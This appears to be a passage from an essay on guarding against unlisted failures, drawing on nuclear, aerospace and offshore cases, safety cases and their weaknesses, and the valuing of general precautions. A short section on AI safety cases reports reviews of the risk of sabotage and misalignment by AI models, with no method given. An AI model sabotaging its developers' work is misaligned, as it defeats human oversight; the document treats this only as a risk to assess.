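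A protective device caused the partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor. Metal from a zirconium liner, which the builders had added in case the core ever melted, came loose and blocked the coolant. According to Charles Perrow, the reactor's outside safety advisers had insisted on the liner. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that reviewers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if the liner broke loose. The operators removed the liner before restarting the reactor, so they evidently thought they could do without it.

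Back-ups are still worth using despite these examples, though each one should be examined. Downer, despite his criticisms, accepts experimental evidence that differently designed back-ups are safer than identical ones, though less safe than independent ones would be. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because the same software error shut down both its guidance computer and an identical spare. Aircraft avoid some of this danger by measuring altitude with air pressure, radar and satellite signals.

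At Fukushima in 2011, having emergency generators of different designs helped only where the whole path from generator to reactor was out of the tsunami's reach. Only one of the site's thirteen emergency generators still supplied power after the tsunami. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and it kept two reactors safe. Two other air-cooled generators survived, but the water flooded the switchgear that connected them.

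### Writing down the doubts

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case cannot contain evidence about a hazard nobody has thought of, but it can show which parts of the argument would fail if such a hazard existed.

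The first protection against unlisted failures is to record the assumptions made about the system. Leong and colleagues imagine a meeting where the managers know that nobody has supplied the operating limits of a piece of equipment, but stopped following up after the design phase. Leong and colleagues propose recording such doubts and revisiting them as the project changes.

Reviewers can then try to defeat the argument. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, they look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. The writers must answer each one or admit that it remains open. In a good safety case, they also state what would make them withdraw it. For the automatic brake, this could be a higher rate of misfires on the road than they estimated.

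A safety case doesn't work if people treat it as a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. Nancy Leveson objects to safety cases more generally, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, while a hazard analyst looks for ways it is not.

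In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed techniques for calculating how confident one should be in safety arguments. They found little evidence that the techniques were trustworthy and showed that the results could be implausible.

### Safety cases for AI

AI developers began to use parts of this practice in 2025. Google DeepMind's September safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. For its August evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to confirm a checklist of assumptions about how it had trained the model. In October, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not completely negligible. It had asked METR and a separate internal team to look for weaknesses in the argument. The EU's code of practice also requires developers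 to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold.

The 2026 reviews suggest that this practice can expose weak arguments but has not yet produced strong ones. METR accepted Anthropic's August estimate mainly because the models' abilities were limited. This is more useful than simple agreement because it implies that the estimate should be withdrawn if the models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

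METR mostly examined the risk of misalignment, which was already on Anthropic's list of threats. Anthropic separately claimed that the list was sufficient, and an unlisted failure would disprove that claim. Searching for such failures would require people from outside AI research as well as AI researchers, much as the war planners needed someone who understood fire. The reviews also depended on Anthropic's consent, whereas an oil company in Britain must show its safety case to the regulator.

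### Which precautions are worth paying for?

Nobody can afford a precaution against every imaginable effect, and each added device may create new hazards. But general measures are easy to undervalue, because a conventional risk assessment includes only their effect on listed accidents.

Suppose a plant has ten listed kinds of accident, each with a chance of one in 10,000 per year, and that unlisted accidents are four times as likely as all the listed ones together. The total chance of an accident is 50 in 10,000 per year. Eliminating one listed kind removes 2 per cent of the risk. A containment building that halves the harm from any accident removes 50 per cent, so it is worth 25 times as much as eliminating one listed kind. An analyst who ignored the unlisted accidents would think it worth only five times as much, and might reject it as too expensive. If containment worked against only half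 of the unlisted accidents, it would still be worth 15 times as much.

Planners can look for such measures by starting with what must keep working and asking which single room, supplier, program or team could stop it, without needing to know how. The fire at Browns Ferry began when a worker used a candle to check for air leaks. Planners could have noticed that cables for several safety systems ran through one place without foreseeing the candle. American regulators later required plants to separate such cables, for example with a fire barrier or with 20 feet of space plus fire detectors and sprinklers.

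A precaution is easier to justify if it also helps with ordinary problems. Lightning arresters mounted on transformers justify their cost by protecting against thunderstorms, and in the Oak Ridge tests they also protected against a simulated nuclear pulse. Spare transformers are useful after a storm, a fire or an act of sabotage. Ordinary use also shows whether the precaution works.

The distance between back-ups still depends on a guess about what might damage them. Twenty feet is enough for many cable fires but not for a flood, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can reach equipment a thousand kilometres apart. Staged release and recovery also depend on the first failure being small enough to survive. Where a first failure could be irreversible or affect everyone at once, more of the money has to go into analysis, outside review and containment before the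 system is switched on.
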